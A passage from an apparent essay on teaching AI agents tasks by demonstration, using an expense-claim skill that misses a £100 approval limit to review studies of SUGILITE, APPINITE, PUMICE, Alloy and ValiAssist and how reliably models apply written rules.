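| £12 lunch | Submit it | Submits it | Passed |
| £35 book | Submit it | Submits it | Passed |
| £240 hotel bill | Get approval, then submit it | Submits it | Passed |

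The intended rule and the learned rule give different results for the hotel bill. The check does not catch the mistake because the model based both the check and the steps on the same recording. If one claim in 20 is above £100, an employee who watches the first ten runs has a 40% chance of seeing such a claim. Even then, the screen shows a successful submission.

She will find the mistake by reading only if she notices that a condition is missing. The experts who checked EduPanel's output also found omissions harder to catch, and her recording contains no large claim to remind her of the condition.

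OpenAI suggests adding hidden preferences and decision points to the draft, and Anthropic recommends explaining aloud how you choose between two options. This advice could help with choices the user knows she is making. But when she claims £12 for lunch, she has no reason to think about approval, so she probably won't mention it.

A capable model may have learned that many employers require approval for large claims, and the agent could prompt her about this or add a warning. It still could not infer the company's limit from the recording. Demonstrating the £240 claim as well would show that some claims need approval, but the limit could still be any of the 205 whole-pound amounts from £35 to £239. Each further demonstration can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding the limit could take eight more, even if she had an expense of exactly the right size each time, whereas she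 could tell the agent "the limit is £100" in one sentence.

### Phone assistants that asked what a demonstration meant

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had already combined demonstrations with spoken explanations in a series of phone assistants. *SUGILITE* (Li, Azaria and Myers, 2017) let a user demonstrate a task in ordinary apps when the assistant did not know how to carry out her spoken command. If she said "order a cup of cappuccino" and then chose cappuccino from a menu, SUGILITE could infer that the drink might change. When an action was ambiguous, a pop-up window prompted her to clarify it. The team found no significant difference in task performance between people with different levels of programming experience. This is encouraging for end users, but it does not show whether they would notice a wrong rule.

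The pop-up appeared after the user had tapped something, when the app might already have moved to another screen. *APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem by holding back the tap until the user had explained it. A user who taps a restaurant in a list may want that particular restaurant, the second result, the closest one in the area or the cheapest steakhouse, so APPINITE prompts her to describe her intention. If her description fits several restaurants, it highlights them all and prompts her to explain what distinguishes the one she chose.

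APPINITE's highlighting shows the user when a description is too broad for the current list. It cannot reveal a wrong description that happens to pick out the restaurant the user meant. For example, if the closest steakhouse is also the cheapest and APPINITE wrongly interprets "best deal" as "closest", it will still highlight the right restaurant.

End users can explain the reasons for their actions when asked. Li and colleagues asked 45 online workers, mostly non-programmers, to describe their actions in a simulated phone, and removed about a third of the responses as irrelevant or careless. Of the rest, 88% explained the user's intention in a way that would help the system generalise, for example "the highest rated action film, which is Dunkirk" rather than just "Dunkirk". With detailed instructions and examples, the figure rose to 100%.

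Six other people, five of them graduate students in technical fields, then tested APPINITE in 20 situations each. They got the intended description on the first try in 106 of 120 cases and corrected the rest by rewording. But the experimenter had pointed to the feature they were supposed to describe, and APPINITE prompted them when a description failed. The study shows that people can explain a known rule to the system, but it did not test whether they would notice if it had learned a different one.

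*PUMICE* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019) studied how people express conditions in instructions, which the expense skill lacks. It asked 58 online workers, 41 of them non-programmers, how they would tell an assistant to do different things in different circumstances. A third of those who saw no app screen used vague terms such as "daytime", compared with 9% of those who saw a screen with the relevant information.

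About half of the 39 descriptions also left out what should happen if the condition was not met, even though all the examples people had seen included it. A human listener could have filled in the missing part in 33% of the descriptions, but not in another 18%.

PUMICE asks about such gaps. In the researchers' example, a user says, "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino."

1. PUMICE asks how to tell whether it is hot, and the user answers that the temperature must be above 85 degrees Fahrenheit.
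2. It asks how to find the temperature, and she points to the figure in a weather app.
3. It asks how to order the drink, and she demonstrates this in the Starbucks app.
4. It asks what to do if it is not hot, and she asks for a hot latte.

The last question could expose a wrong rule before the weather changes, but PUMICE asks it only because the user mentioned a condition. The employee who says "file my expenses" mentions no condition, so her command would not lead PUMICE to ask about large claims.

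In the lab study, ten people each taught PUMICE four tasks. Six had never programmed or had used only tools such as Excel functions. Li and colleagues conclude that people with little or no programming experience could create the automations. However, the researchers asked participants to keep trying until each automation worked, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore does not show how many people would have stopped too early on their own, or how much PUMICE's questions helped.

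### Alloy: the learned procedure as a graph

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that is closer to the products of 2026. While the user demonstrates a task, Alloy draws a graph beside the web page. Each box stands for a part of the task, such as "find reviews", and contains instructions for a language-model agent. The user can add, delete or reconnect boxes, edit their instructions or record a part again.

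Alloy keeps all the values from the demonstration, such as the name of a phone, until the user describes a new task. It then determines which values can vary. One model replaces these with placeholders, and another fills the placeholders in. The user can read the changed boxes before running them. In the paper's walkthrough, a user asks for the "Huawei Mate 60 Pro", but the boxes show "Huawei Mate 50", and the walkthrough continues without mentioning the mismatch. This is presumably a slip in the writing, but a real user would have to catch this kind of error.

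Twelve people aged 20 to 24 tested Alloy, and 11 of them had used web agents before. Li and colleagues do not report their programming experience, so we don't know how many were end users. Each person did three tasks: posting on social media, planning a trip and collecting news about visa rules. They did one task with Alloy, one by building the graph by hand and one by writing instructions for a single agent.

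| Method | Satisfied with the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Demonstrating with Alloy | 9 of 12 |
| Building the graph by hand | 10 of 12 |
| Writing instructions | 7 of 12 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. On the two harder tasks, participants rated their success significantly higher with Alloy than with written instructions (6.1 versus 4.6 out of 7). They also rated the graph easy to understand (6.5 out of 7).

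But only two of the 12 told the researchers afterwards that they had noticed the graph changing while they demonstrated. People busy with a task evidently pay little attention to a panel beside it. Eager's green highlights, by contrast, appeared on the item the user was about to select.

Some participants did find errors later. One saw that the graph put two independent parts of the task in sequence and rearranged it before running it. Another saw the wrong departure details in the finished trip plan and corrected the instructions in the box that produced them. The researchers did not plant errors or count how many errors participants missed. Participants decided for themselves whether a result was satisfactory, so a wrong rule that produced a good trip plan would have counted as a success.

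The graph also could not show conditions or loops. If the employee demonstrated her small claims in Alloy, the graph would be a row of boxes ending in "submit the claim". She could add the £100 limit only by writing it into a box's instructions.

### ValiAssist: showing where a rule would apply

A user who forgets a condition while reading a rule may still recognise a case that the rule handles badly. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows such cases to instructors who review AI-written feedback on students' programs. The instructor gives the demonstration by revising one feedback message.

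1. The instructor revises a message, for instance by inviting a struggling student to office hours.
2. ValiAssist generates several rules that could explain the change. Each has a "when" part and a "then" part, such as "when the code has severe issues and the feedback does not mention office hours, then add an invitation".
3. It tries the rules on the original message and suggests the one whose result comes closest to the instructor's version.
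4. The instructor can edit the rule and apply it to other students' messages. ValiAssist highlights the words that met each condition and proposes a revision, which she can accept or reject.

The third step cannot determine when the rule should apply. The conditions "when the code has severe issues" and "when the code has any error" lead to the same revision of a message about a badly broken program. They lead to different results for a student who has made one small mistake, and the fourth step lets the instructor see what happens to that student's message.

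Sixteen people with experience in programming and teaching used ValiAssist and a version in which a language model applied rules written as plain sentences. This second version is the closest thing in these studies to Codex and Claude skills, but the participants were not end users.

| Measure | ValiAssist | Plain-language rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a participant's own rules that the approved feedback satisfied | 91% | 57% |
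| Average number of changes to the rules while applying them | 2.75 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of faulty rules after participants had corrected them | 77% | 32% |
| Average number of messages approved | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Confidence in creating the right rules, out of 7 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

All the differences are significant except the one in the number of messages approved. In the correction task, the structured rules and highlighted evidence helped people repair a rule. The task did not test whether they also helped people notice a wrong rule, because Tang and colleagues had chosen the faulty rules and told participants to fix them.

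The 91% measures whether the feedback followed the rules participants had created, which may not have been the rules they wanted, so it doesn't measure detection either. But participants changed their rules about six times as often with ValiAssist, usually after seeing how the rules affected other messages. This suggests they were finding cases they had not anticipated.

In the version with plain-language rules, one participant wrote five rules, never returned to them and kept accepting revisions that broke most of them. With ValiAssist, the same person made small corrections by hand and watched for mismatches. Another participant got very poor results with plain-language rules but still thought the approach "would be very powerful if it could work".

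### When the agent departs from a correct instruction

Suppose the employee finds the gap in her expense skill and adds "get approval for claims over £100". She then files one claim with three receipts of £40 each. The agent may compare the limit with each receipt or with the £120 total, and its choice may vary between runs. She could reread the skill without noticing this ambiguity.

Tang and colleagues measured how reliably a model applies a written rule. Two of them revised 40 messages and wrote down the intention behind each revision. For each intention, they picked six other messages and decided whether it called for changing each one, which gave 240 test cases. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the same cases using either the written intention or the rule that ValiAssist had inferred. The last column below is derived from the paper's other figures.

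| Rule given to the model | Correct decisions | Share of necessary changes it recognised | Share of other messages it wrongly marked for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own words | 65% | 99% | About 74% |
| The rule ValiAssist inferred | 68% | 69% | About 31% |

Given the person's own words, the model marked almost every message that needed a change, but also most of those that did not. So a precise statement of what someone wants can still lead to the wrong behaviour. A different prompt might have made the model more selective, and newer models are probably better at this. But "claims over £100" would still be ambiguous, because it could refer to a receipt or a total.

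The model was not fully consistent either. Tang and colleagues applied ten inferred rules to the same messages three times, at the model's least random setting. Agreement between the runs was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A user who tests a skill once may therefore see a correct result that the agent does not repeat.

ValiAssist's way of showing where a rule applies could also work for an expense skill. Before submitting anything, the agent could list what it would do with each of last year's claims. The employee would then see the £240 hotel bill among the claims it planned to submit without approval. If last year's claims were all small, the agent would have to invent a large one, as REGAE invents test strings.

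Neither company's instructions describe such a preview. Anthropic advises users to test a new skill with a few different prompts, but leaves them to think of the prompts. An employee who has only small claims in mind will probably test it only on small claims. If she tries a large one, the agent may actually submit it.
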